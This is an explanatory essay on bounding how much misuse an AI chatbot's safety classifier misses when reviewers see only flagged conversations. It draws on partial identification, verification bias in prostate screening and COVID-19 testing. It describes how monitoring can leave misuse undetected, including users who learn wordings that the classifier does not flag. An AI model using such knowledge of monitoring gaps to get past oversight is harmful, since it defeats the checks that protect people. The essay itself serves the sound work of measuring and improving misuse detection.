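# Estimating how much misuse an AI classifier misses when only flagged conversations are reviewed

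## What reviewing only flagged conversations can and cannot show

Companies that run AI chatbots forbid some uses, such as writing malware or planning violence. To enforce these rules, they use classifiers, automated systems that flag likely misuse, and people review some of the flagged conversations. The reviewers can count false alarms but not missed misuse, because they never see unflagged conversations. A company that reviews only flagged conversations therefore cannot calculate its classifier's false-negative rate, the share of all misuse that the classifier misses. But it can work out the range in which the rate must lie, and then ask which further facts or assumptions would narrow that range.

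### From classifier to reviewer

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are prompted or specially trained versions of the company's Claude model. Several can run at once, each looking for one type of harm, and they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Some systems also rank what they find. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding and gives it a priority score for human review.

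When a classifier produces a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. A lower threshold misses less misuse but gives reviewers more false alarms to read. Anthropic describes the same tradeoff for the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, which deliberately block some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more harmless requests and lets fewer dangerous ones through. Those classifiers block requests immediately, whereas a monitoring classifier may only queue conversations for review.

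According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or poses little risk. At Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to business customers, another AI model usually reviews the flagged material, and it may receive only a sample. Employees do the review when the automated one is unavailable or its confidence is too low.

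AI companies also find some misuse that their classifiers did not flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) mentions reports from users and outsiders, and Anthropic has investigators who look for patterns that its existing detection might miss. But the cases that people happen to notice, or that investigators go looking for, are not a representative sample of the misuse that classifiers miss.

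The figures that companies publish have the same gap. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the second half of 2025. These figures cover only users whom Anthropic caught or believed it had caught. Appeals can expose wrongful bans, but not misuse that went unnoticed. The 1.45 million bans are therefore consistent with Anthropic catching nearly all misuse or only a small part of it. Reviewing flagged conversations can reveal false alarms, however. When Anthropic ran a classifier for nuclear-weapons content on a percentage of its traffic, for instance, it found that some of the flagged conversations were benign.

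### The measures, and a running example

All the arithmetic uses an invented service that handles 10,000,000 conversations. Its classifier flags 10,000 of them, and reviewers read all 10,000 and confirm 3,000 as misuse. For simplicity, the reviewers never make a mistake, and the service has no other way of finding misuse.

| | Misuse | Not misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
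| Not flagged | unknown | unknown | 9,990,000 |
| Total | unknown | unknown | 10,000,000 |

Six measures describe this table. Two of them have known values.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (π) | Share of all conversations that the classifier flags | 0.1% |
| Precision (p) | Share of flagged conversations that reviewers confirm as misuse | 30% |
| False omission rate (q) | Share of unflagged conversations that are misuse | unknown |
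| Prevalence | Share of all conversations, flagged or not, that are misuse | unknown, at least 0.03% |
| Recall | Share of all misuse that the classifier flags | unknown |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | Share of all misuse that the classifier does not flag | unknown |

Recall and the false-negative rate add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. Doctors call recall "sensitivity", and lawyers call the false omission rate "elusion".

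The false omission rate and the false-negative rate are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the number of misuse conversations the classifier missed. The false omission rate divides that number by the 9,990,000 unflagged conversations, which are nearly all of the service's traffic. The false-negative rate divides it by the total number of misuse conversations, which may be a few thousand, so it can be large even when the false omission rate is tiny.

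### The formula, and what the reviews leave out

Misuse that the classifier flagged makes up a share πp of all conversations: the flag rate times the precision. In the example that is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 3,000 in 10,000,000. Misuse that it did not flag makes up a share (1 − π)q, the unflagged share times the false omission rate. The two together are the prevalence. The false-negative rate is the unflagged part divided by the whole:

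FNR = (1 − π)q / (πp + (1 − π)q)

With the example's numbers this becomes FNR = 0.999q / (0.0003 + 0.999q), and only q is missing.

The company can calculate π from its logs without reviewing anything, and p comes from the reviewers' verdicts. But q depends on the 9,990,000 conversations that nobody reviewed, and a precision of 30% gives no information about it. The same 3,000 confirmed cases out of 10,000 flags could come from a service with 3,000 cases of misuse in total or from one with 3 million. If the company assumed that unflagged conversations are misuse as often as flagged ones, q would also be 30% and the FNR would be 99.9%, the same as for a classifier that flagged one conversation in a thousand at random. A real classifier presumably does better than chance, but the reviews don't show how much better.

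Without any assumption about the unflagged conversations, q can be anything from 0 to 1. If q = 0, the classifier missed nothing and the FNR is 0. If q = 1, every unflagged conversation was misuse and the FNR is 9,990,000 / 9,993,000, or 99.97%. These are the worst-case bounds. The FNR rises continuously with q, so every value between them is possible, and reviewing only flagged conversations cannot narrow the range.

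The upper end is clearly implausible, since it would count everyone who asks a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheet help as misusing it. That judgment comes from general knowledge of how people use chatbots, not from the flagged reviews. The worst-case bounds deliberately exclude such knowledge, so that anyone who adds it later has to state it and say how far it can be trusted.

Common sense also helps less than one might hope, because it rules out large values of q and the small ones are where the trouble lies:

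| False omission rate (q) | Missed misuse | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 3% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 25% |
| 0.03% | about 3,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 77% |
| 1% | about 100,000 | 97% |
| 100% | 9,990,000 | 99.97% |

A classifier can have a very low false omission rate and still miss half of all misuse. Suppose it flags 10,000 of 10,000,000 conversations, and 3,000 of those are misuse. If its false omission rate is 0.03%, it also misses 2,997 cases, which is an FNR of 50%. Its overall accuracy is still 99.9%, even with 7,000 false alarms and 2,997 misses. Unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones 999 to 1, so a 0.03% rate of misuse among them produces about as many cases as a 30% rate among flagged conversations.

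To claim an FNR of 10% or less, the company would have to know that it missed no more than 333 cases, about one in 30,000 unflagged conversations. Saying that misuse is "rare" among unflagged conversations is too vague to support that claim, because the word could describe a rate of one in 1,000, which gives an FNR of 77%, or one in 100,000, which gives 3%.

### Partial identification

Economists call this situation partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if unlimited data of the same kind, combined with the stated assumptions, would only narrow it to a range, and point-identified if they would fix a single value. According to Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), economists and statisticians were computing bounds of this general sort nearly a century ago, but the systematic study of them began with Charles Manski in 1989.

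Manski's example in that first paper was homelessness. A researcher interviews a random sample of homeless people and wants to know what share of them have a home six months later, but by then can find only some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher interviewed 100 people and found 80 again, 40 of whom had a home. The share would be 40% if none of the missing 20 had a home and 60% if all of them did, so the true share must lie between 40% and 60%.

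Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives such bounds from the law of total probability, which splits the probability of an event into a part for people whose outcomes were observed and a part for everyone else. The prevalence of misuse likewise splits into πp for flagged conversations and (1 − π)q for unflagged ones. The width of the resulting range equals the share of cases with no observed outcome. In the homelessness example that was 20 percentage points, which is narrow enough to be useful. In the running example it is 99.9 points, because the company leaves almost every conversation unlabelled, and the prevalence of misuse could be anywhere from 0.03% to 99.93%.

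Narrowing the range requires adding something, often an assumption. Manski warns that the more a researcher assumes, the less reason others have to believe the result, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A researcher can always assume enough to get a single number, usually by supposing that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Molinari points out that this assumption is non-refutable, meaning that the available data could never contradict it. Any assumption a company makes about q alone is also non-refutable, so reviewing flagged conversations cannot show that it is wrong. Support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the classifier works or how people who misuse the service behave.

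### Why more reviews of the same kind do not help

Collecting more data reduces sampling error, the error that comes from looking at some cases instead of all of them. Suppose the reviewers had time for only 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged conversations, picked at random, and confirmed misuse in 300. They would estimate precision at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 33%. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples.) Reading the other 9,000 would eliminate the sampling error for this batch.

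The bounds on the FNR would hardly change, since the upper end is 99.97% whether precision is 27% or 33%. Waiting for more traffic does not help either. At ten times the volume, with 100,000,000 conversations, 100,000 flags and 30,000 confirmed cases, the range is still 0 to 99.97%. Molinari explains that larger samples reduce sampling error, but an identification problem remains until someone collects a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes.

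A confidence interval and a pair of bounds both give a range, but they describe different kinds of uncertainty. The confidence interval is wide because the reviewers read too few conversations, while the bounds are wide because they read only flagged ones. An analyst may need both, since each end of the bounds depends on estimates that have sampling error. The bounds also don't show which values inside them are more likely, so the midpoint, about 50%, is not a best guess.

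New information can move one end of the range without moving the other. If tips from outsiders led the company to 500 cases of misuse among the unflagged conversations, there would be at least 500 missed cases in addition to the 3,000 caught, so the FNR would be at least 500 / 3,500, or 14%. The upper end would stay at 99.97%, because finding 500 misses doesn't limit how many others there could be. If the company could instead defend the claim that at most one unflagged conversation in a thousand is misuse, the upper end would fall to 77% and the lower end would stay at zero. A company that wants to show its monitoring works needs to lower the upper end, which is usually harder than raising the lower end.

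Each of the eight cases below adds an assumption or a different kind of data, and several change only one limit, upper or lower, on the estimate of missed misuse. The cases include bail and loan decisions, where researchers call the problem selective labels, and document searches for lawsuits, where lawyers review an audit sample, a random selection of the files the search discarded.

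## Prostate cancer screening, where high test results led to biopsy

The PSA test measures the blood level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein made by the prostate. A high level can be a sign of cancer, but confirming cancer requires a biopsy, in which a doctor uses a needle to remove small samples of the prostate. For years doctors recommended biopsies mainly to men whose PSA was above a threshold, usually 4 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml), so they knew how often a high result meant cancer but had little idea how many men with lower results also had it.

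The blood test corresponds to the AI company's classifier and the biopsy to its human review. Unlike the unflagged conversations, which no one reviews, some men below the threshold did have biopsies, for instance after a doctor felt something suspicious during a physical exam. Medical statisticians have spent decades working out how to use a few such patients to learn about the men who had no biopsy.

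### How selective biopsies inflate sensitivity

The simplest way to estimate the PSA test's sensitivity, or recall, is to count only the men who had a biopsy. This overestimates sensitivity, because a high PSA was the main reason for a biopsy. Statisticians call this verification bias.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates the bias with 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have a disease. The test catches 80 of the 100, a sensitivity of 80%, and gives false alarms for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Suppose doctors verify all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones. They will confirm all 80 cases the test caught and find two of the 20 it missed. The sensitivity will appear to be 80/82, or 98%, and the false-negative rate will appear to be 2% instead of 20%.

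The estimate of precision is still correct, however. Of the 170 patients with positive results, 80 have the disease, so precision is 47% no matter how few negative results the doctors verify.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through it for an invented screening programme with 500 patients. An imaging test finds something abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Another 40 patients have a biopsy despite normal images, and five of them turn out to have cancer. Counting only patients who had biopsies, the sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. The correction takes three steps:

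1. Among patients with abnormal images, 50 of the 75 biopsies found cancer. Applying that share to all 100 patients gives about 67 cancers.
2. Among patients with normal images, 5 of the 40 biopsies found cancer. Applying that share to all 400 patients gives 50 cancers.
3. The corrected sensitivity is the cancers with abnormal images divided by all cancers, or 67/117, which is 57%.

Each of the 40 patients with normal images and a biopsy now represents ten patients, so the five known misses count as 50. This raises the false-negative rate from 9% to 43%.

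For AI monitoring, the correction is the earlier formula for the FNR with an estimate, q̂, in place of the unknown false omission rate:

FNR = (1 − π)q̂ / (πp + (1 − π)q̂)

Here q̂ is the share of misuse among whatever unflagged conversations someone happened to review. Using it in place of q requires the assumption that the unverified answers are missing at random. In medical terms, among people with the same test result, those whom doctors verified and those whom they did not must have the disease equally often:

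P(D | T, V = 1) = P(D | T, V = 0)

D stands for having the disease, T for the test result, and V is 1 for people whom doctors verified and 0 for everyone else. Despite the name, doctors don't have to choose patients at random. They can verify most positive results and few negative ones, as long as, among patients with the same test result, those they verify are as likely to have the disease as those they don't.

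Real doctors may well pick the patients who seem most ill. Alonzo applies the correction to a study of 487 people who came to a hospital with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. Doctors checked 78 of them for coronary artery disease with angiography, an invasive examination of the arteries, and found it in 43 of the 50 with positive scans and 15 of the 28 with negative scans. The correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%, because it applies the rate of 15 in 28 to all 407 patients with negative scans. But the doctors presumably had some reason to send those 28 for an invasive examination. If they had worse symptoms than the other patients with negative scans, the rate is too high for those others and the true sensitivity is above 24%.

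The hospital's data cannot show whether the assumption holds. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, points out that the assumption requires unrecorded information to have played no part in who got verified, and researchers can't check that without the information.

But they can drop the assumption and calculate every result that the missing diagnoses allow. Kosinski and Barnhart proposed this in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003), and called the set of possible results the "test ignorance region". For the chest-pain patients, the sensitivity would be 10% if all 379 unchecked patients with negative scans had the disease and none of the 30 unchecked patients with positive scans did. It would be 83% if none of the 379 had the disease and all of the 30 did. These are worst-case bounds like those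 in the running example, except that the 15 known misses keep the upper bound well below 100%.

The region also covers specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Whatever the missing diagnoses were, the uncorrected estimates of 74% sensitivity and 65% specificity could not both be right, but the corrected estimates could be.

### Few false negatives, or none

If nobody verifies any negative results, q̂ is zero divided by zero and the correction is undefined. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, calls this "extreme verification bias". A company that reviews only flagged conversations has this problem. Researchers can still compare the sensitivity of two tests given to the same patients. In Broemeling's invented example, 82 patients have both a CT and an MRI scan, and biopsies confirm lung cancer in 26 patients with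 positive CT scans and 23 with positive MRI scans. However many cancers both scans missed, the sensitivity of CT is 26/23 times that of MRI. Similarly, a company that reviewed everything flagged by either of two classifiers could rank them by recall without knowing the recall of either.

The correction can be computed with only one verified negative, but the result is unreliable. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a trial in which 403 men had a PSA test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because software had marked something on his MRI scan. The biopsy found no clinically significant cancer, so the correction counts the other 220 men as free of it too, and the estimated sensitivity of the PSA test falls only from 37.5% to 36.4%. If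 the biopsy had found cancer, the correction would have counted those 220 men as additional cases, and the estimate would have fallen below 3%.

In Cronin and Vickers's programme of 500 patients, the 40 biopsies of patients with normal images found five cancers, which gave a corrected sensitivity of 57%. It would have been 77% with two cancers, 87% with one and 100% with none.

To see how much this matters in a larger study, Cronin and Vickers simulated one with 5,000 people, about 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random person with the disease has a higher test result than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They set the true AUC to 0.75 and then hid most of the diagnoses, keeping more of them for people with high results. The hidden diagnoses were missing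 at random by design, because only the test result affected which diagnoses they kept.

In five runs on the same 5,000 people, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852. They then repeated the whole simulation 2,000 times for each of several patterns of verification. "Missed cases" in this table means verified people who had the disease despite a test result in the lowest fifth:

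| Who was verified | Runs with no missed cases | Middle 95% of AUC estimates | 95% confidence intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | not applicable | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 10%, mostly people with high results | 83% | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 60%, mostly people with high results | 1% | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10%, spread more evenly | 25% | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost nobody with a low result | 98% | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

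The estimates were right or nearly right on average, but any single study could be far off. With 10% verified, mostly people with high results, a study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100. Verifying 60% didn't help if it left out people with low results, because the estimate depends on how many missed cases the researchers find. The confidence intervals did not fully reflect this uncertainty. Cronin and Vickers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the same data, and resampling a dataset with no missed cases can't produce one.

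Published studies have had this problem. In one, 435 women took a test for human papillomavirus. The researchers found no missed cases of cervical cancer and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for detecting it, but Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%. The estimate from a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases was much more stable. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

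### Biopsies for men with low PSA

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial included biopsies of men whose PSA was below the threshold. It ran in the United States from 1993 to 2003 and enrolled 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or older, all with a PSA of 3.0 ng/ml or less at the start. Each year the men had a PSA test and a physical examination, and doctors recommended a biopsy if the PSA exceeded 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. After seven years, they recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA.

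*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) reported on 8,575 men in the placebo group. Of these, 5,587 had at least one biopsy, and 1,225 of those had cancer. At a cutoff of 4.1 ng/ml, the PSA test had a sensitivity of 20.5%, so it missed about four in five cancers. Lowering the cutoff to 1.1 ng/ml raised the sensitivity to 83.4%, but 61% of the men without cancer tested positive.

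Researchers who relied on ordinary diagnoses had obtained very different figures. In a Finnish screening trial, cancers in men below the threshold counted only if they were diagnosed before the next round of screening. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* gives an uncorrected sensitivity of 86.3% for that trial at a cutoff of 4 ng/ml.

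Verification bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 86.3% and 20.5%. The American trial excluded men who started with a high PSA, whose cancers the test would have caught most easily, and about a third of the men in the analysis never had a biopsy. The trial also counted any cancer a biopsy found, including small ones that might never have caused symptoms. The test was better at detecting the most aggressive cancers, with an AUC of 0.827 compared with 0.678 for all cancers. Similarly, an AI company's measured recall depends on whether it counts borderline requests as misuse.

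The trial also cast doubt on an earlier use of the Begg–Greenes correction. In 2003 Rinaa Punglia and colleagues studied 6,691 men who had taken a PSA test, 705 of whom had biopsies, and reported a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. CAP Today carried the objection that whatever led men to have a biopsy was related to whether they had cancer, which would violate the correction's assumption. Cronin and Vickers noticed that the estimate implied no missed cancers among roughly 2,300 men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9 ng/ml, whereas the Prevention Trial's results suggest well over 100. Finding just one cancer in that group would have lowered the AUC to about 0.78.

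### Ten reported conversations

Suppose that users of the invented AI service reported 10 of the unflagged conversations, and reviewers found misuse in two of them. Among the reviewed conversations, the classifier caught 3,000 of 3,002 cases, an FNR of 0.07%. The Begg–Greenes correction applies the rate of 2 in 10 to all 9,990,000 unflagged conversations, which implies 1,998,000 missed cases and an FNR of 1,998,000 / 2,001,000, or 99.85%. Each reported conversation represents 999,000 unflagged ones, so a single review can change the result drastically. If reviewers had found one case of misuse among the ten, the FNR would still be 99.7%, but if they had found none, it would be zero.

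An estimate of 99.85% means that a fifth of all conversations are misuse, which is hard to believe. The estimate is probably off because people don't report conversations at random. They report a conversation because something in it looks wrong, so reports should contain far more misuse than ordinary traffic. Reports may also miss some kinds of misuse entirely. Someone who privately asks a chatbot for help with malware is unlikely to report the conversation, and nobody else may see it.

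Alonzo describes an extension of the correction by Xiao-Hua Zhou that allows for this kind of selection. It uses a ratio, λ, which here is how many times likelier users are to report an unflagged conversation if it is misuse than if it is harmless. The reports contained two cases of misuse and eight harmless conversations, a ratio of 1 to 4. Among all unflagged conversations the ratio would then be 1 to 4λ:

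| How many times likelier users are to report misuse (λ) | Missed misuse | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 1,998,000 | 99.85% |
| 100 | about 24,900 | 89% |
| 1,000 | about 2,500 | 45% |
| 10,000 | about 250 | 8% |

The ten reviews are compatible with every row, so the company cannot learn λ from them. Without an assumption about λ, the reviews only add two known misses, which raises the lower bound on the FNR from zero to 0.07% and leaves the upper bound at 99.97%.

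Better records could make the missing-at-random assumption more credible. Alonzo advises researchers to record everything that might affect who gets verified, as do de Groot and colleagues. An AI company could record the classifier's exact score, the topic and language, the account's earlier violations and whether other people could see the conversation. The assumption then has to hold only among conversations that are alike in all these ways.

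The exact score matters because risk varies among cases below the threshold. According to CancerNetwork, the share of men with prostate cancer was 7% at a PSA of 0.5 ng/ml or less, 10% between 0.6 and 1.0, and 17% between 1.1 and 2.0. Suppose the company's records show that 90,000 unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold, and that eight of the ten reports came from this group, including both cases of misuse. Applying the rate of 2 in 8 to the 90,000 gives 22,500 missed cases. The other two reports were harmless, so the correction adds no missed cases from the remaining 9,900,000 conversations, and the FNR falls to 88%.

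That is more plausible than 99.85%, but the estimate for 9,900,000 conversations now depends on two reviews. If one had been misuse, the correction would have added 4,950,000 missed cases. Dividing the traffic into smaller groups makes the assumption easier to believe but leaves fewer reviews in each group. Users may also still have reported the worst conversations within each group. The company could avoid that problem by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations, as Cronin and Vickers suggest for patients with negative tests, but the sample would have to be large enough to find more than a handful of misses.

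## Early COVID-19 testing, where the sick were tested first

In the spring of 2020, tests for the new coronavirus were scarce, and people usually needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get one. Governments could count infections among the people they tested but had no results for anyone else. They could not use the Begg–Greenes correction, which needs at least a few results from the group that selection left out. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari instead relied on the fact that tests went first to the people most likely to be infected.

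### Infections in Illinois, New York and Italy

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used public counts of tests and positive results. By 6 April about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test. To bound the share of each population that had ever been infected, they made three assumptions:

1. Positive results are always right.
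2. Between 10% and 40% of negative results are wrong.
3. Untested people were infected no more often than tested people.

The third assumption is monotone selection. With C for infection and T for having taken a test, it is

P(C = 1 | T = 0) ≤ P(C = 1 | T = 1)

About 41% of New York's tests were positive. For every 100,000 New Yorkers, the assumptions give these limits:

| Group | People | Fewest infected | Most infected |
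|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 694 | 694 | 694 |
| Negative test | 1,006 | 101 | 402 |
| No test | 98,300 | 0 | about 63,400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 795 | about 64,500 |

At most 1,096 of the 1,700 tested people (64.5%) were infected. Under monotone selection, the infection rate among untested people can't be higher than that, so 64.5% is also the upper bound for the whole population. Without that assumption, all 98,300 untested people could have been infected, and the upper bound would be 99.4%. The lower bound is 0.8% either way, because monotone selection allows for no infections among untested people.

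Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, accepts monotone selection but objects to the second assumption. If up to 40% of negative results can be wrong, the upper bound cannot fall below 40%, even if every test comes back negative. Stoye instead assumes that the test's sensitivity is between 70% and 95%. The infection rate among tested people is then the share of positive results divided by the sensitivity. For New York that is at most 0.408 / 0.7, or 58.3%.

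| Place, 6 April 2020 | Manski and Molinari's bounds | Stoye's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.1% to 51.7% | 0.1% to 27.9% |
| New York | 0.8% to 64.5% | 0.7% to 58.3% |
| Italy | 0.3% to 51.0% | 0.2% to 26.3% |

Antibody surveys later better estimated the true rates. Rosenberg, Tesoriero and colleagues (2020), in *Cumulative incidence and diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection in New York*, tested 15,101 shoppers at grocery stores and estimated that 14.0% of the state's adults had caught the virus by 29 March. Doctors had diagnosed only 8.9% of those infections, so testing had missed about 91%. In Italy, 2.5% of people had antibodies between late May and mid-July, according to the Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19, the results of the seroprevalence survey illustrated*. The share infected by early April was presumably no higher.

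Both estimates fell within the bounds, but Manski and Molinari's upper bound for Italy was about 20 times the survey's figure. Monotone selection allows for untested people being infected as often as tested people, but their actual infection rate was far lower.

### The same assumption for an AI classifier

In the running example, monotone selection means that unflagged conversations are misuse no more often than flagged ones, or q ≤ p. The FNR is highest when q = p:

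FNR ≤ (1 − π)p / (πp + (1 − π)p) = 1 − π

The precision cancels out, so the upper bound is the share of conversations the classifier did not flag, 99.9%. The assumption lowers this bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point from its worst-case value of 99.97%. The lower bound stays at zero.

Monotone selection is far more useful for bounding prevalence, which is what Manski and Molinari wanted to know. It lowers the upper bound from 99.93% to 30%. But 30% of 10,000,000 conversations would still be 3,000,000 cases of misuse, of which the classifier would have caught only 3,000.

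Monotone selection is easy to believe because it is a weak assumption. It holds whenever the classifier flags misuse at least as often as it flags harmless conversations, which is true of any classifier that does better than chance on average. But it only guarantees a recall at least equal to the flag rate, which random flagging would also achieve. The company flags one in a thousand conversations, so the guaranteed minimum recall is 0.1%, compared with 50% if it flagged half of them.

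Stoye also considers stronger versions of the assumption. He supposes that the odds of getting a test are at least κ times as high for infected people as for uninfected people. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) Monotone selection is the case κ = 1. Raising κ to 5 lowers the upper bound on New York's infection rate from 58.3% to 26.4%, but has little effect on the FNR in the running example:

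| Odds of a flag for misuse, as a multiple of the odds for harmless conversations | Upper bound on FNR |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.9% |
| At least 5 | 99.6% |
| At least 1,000 | 59% |
| At least 13,000 | about 10% |

A classifier could reach a multiple of 13,000 by flagging 90% of misuse and 0.07% of harmless conversations. But the company would know that it flags 90% of misuse only if it already knew the classifier's recall.

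### Groups with more testing

Monotone selection is more informative where testing is common. Sacks, Menachemi and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn about SARS-CoV-2 prevalence from testing and hospital data?*, applied it to Indiana hospital patients admitted for reasons unrelated to COVID-19, such as childbirth or car accidents. From May 2020, hospitals tested 25% to 40% of these patients, while at most about 3% of the state's population took a test in any week.

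To draw conclusions about the whole state, the researchers also assumed that these patients were infected at least as often as the general population. This assumption lowered the upper bound on the share of people with an active infection from 4.5% to 2.2% for the week of 12 June. The resulting bounds contained the estimates from a separate survey that tested a random sample of Indiana's population.

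An AI company might have a similar group. Suppose staff read 20,000 of the 50,000 conversations in a trial of a new feature, to check the quality of the answers, and noticed 20 cases of misuse, or 0.1%. The rate across the whole service would be at most 0.1% if misuse is no more common in the unread trial conversations than in the ones staff read, and no more common in ordinary conversations than in trial ones. The service would then have at most 10,000 cases of misuse, of which the classifier caught 3,000, so the FNR would be at most 70%. Allowing for sampling error raises that limit to about 81%.

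This upper bound is much lower than 99.9%, but the second assumption is doubtful. People who join a trial may behave better than usual because they expect staff to read their conversations.

The company could also temporarily lower the classifier's threshold. In *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024) took a comparable approach with American COVID-19 data, measuring how the share of positive results changed with the number of people tested. They used the trend to estimate infections among people who weren't tested, and concluded that the country had 12 infections for every identified case in the first wave.

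Suppose the company reviewed the 10,000 conversations that scored just below its threshold and found 300 cases of misuse, or 3%. The original threshold missed those 300, so its FNR is at least 300 / 3,300, or 9%. If misuse is no more common among conversations with lower scores, the upper bound falls to 99.0%.

### Where monotone selection can fail

As Sacks and colleagues point out, monotone selection has to hold only on average. The assumption can hold even though some people avoid tests because they dread the result, as long as they don't outweigh those who seek a test because they feel ill. But anyone who applies it to a subgroup has to defend it for that subgroup.

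Dividing the traffic into subgroups can lower the upper bound on the FNR. Suppose 9,900,000 conversations are about everyday topics, and reviewers confirm 50 of the 5,000 flags there, or 1%. The other 100,000 are about sensitive topics such as hacking, and reviewers confirm 2,950 of 5,000 flags, or 59%. Under monotone selection within each group, at most 98,950 cases are missed in the first group and 56,050 in the second. The total is 155,000, compared with 2,997,000 for the undivided traffic, and the upper bound falls from 99.9% to 98.1%.

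Monotone selection could fail among users who adapt to the classifier. Suppose 20,000 conversations come from people who have learned which wordings it flags. It flags 100 of these conversations, mostly harmless questions that contain suspicious words, and reviewers confirm five as misuse. Monotone selection implies that at most 5% of the other 19,900 conversations, or 995, are misuse. But if these users put their harmful requests in wordings that the classifier doesn't recognise, the true figure could be 10%, or 1,990, and reviewers would still confirm only five of the 100 flagged conversations.

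Such a group could exist even though the assumption holds for the service as a whole, where 30% of flags are misuse. The company would make an error only if it applied the assumption to the group separately, and its limit for that group would then be half the true number of missed cases.

### When the reference test makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reviewers in the running example are always right. Medical researchers often make the same assumption about the reference test, the established test they compare a new one with. If the reference test misses some infections, their estimate of the new test's false-negative rate can be wrong.

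Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives bounds on the new test's true performance. For this, the researcher has to know the reference test's sensitivity and specificity, at least approximately. The reference test must also give a positive result more often to people with the disease than to people without it.

Obradović applies the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that its developer, Abbott, had compared with PCR, a laboratory test. Based on earlier research, he assumes that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. Abbott's study included 460 people with recent symptoms. PCR was positive for 117 of them, and BinaxNOW was positive for 99 of those 117. Its "apparent" false-negative rate was therefore 18/117, or 15.4%. The bounds on the true rate follow in three steps:

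1. If PCR detects 90% of infections, 117 / 0.9 = 130 people were infected, and PCR missed 13.
2. BinaxNOW was positive for five people with negative PCR results, so it caught between zero and five of those 13.
3. BinaxNOW therefore caught between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections, which gives a false-negative rate between 20% and about 24%.

A further assumption can narrow the range. Both tests use swabs, usually from the same part of the body, so if the virus is absent there, both will probably miss the infection. Obradović calls this a "tendency to wrongly agree" and assumes that BinaxNOW detects at most half of the infections that PCR misses. In Abbott's study, that would be 6.5 of the 13, which is above the existing limit of five, so the bounds don't change. In a second, independent study, the assumption raises the lower bound on the false-negative rate for people without symptoms from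 28.8% to 33.1%.

| People tested | Apparent false-negative rate | Bounds on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott's study, recent symptoms | 15.4% | 20.0% to 23.9% |
| Independent study, recent symptoms | 18.1% | 25.6% to 26.3% |
| Independent study, no symptoms | 31.2% | 33.1% to 38.1% |

Obradović emphasises that the true rates could be up to 3.17 times the advertised rate for people with symptoms and 4.59 times for people without. The advertised rate of 8.3% came from early results of Abbott's study, so these ratios also reflect differences between the groups tested. Within the independent study, correcting for PCR's mistakes raises the rate by at most 8 percentage points for people with symptoms and 7 for people without.

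### When reviewers clear real misuse

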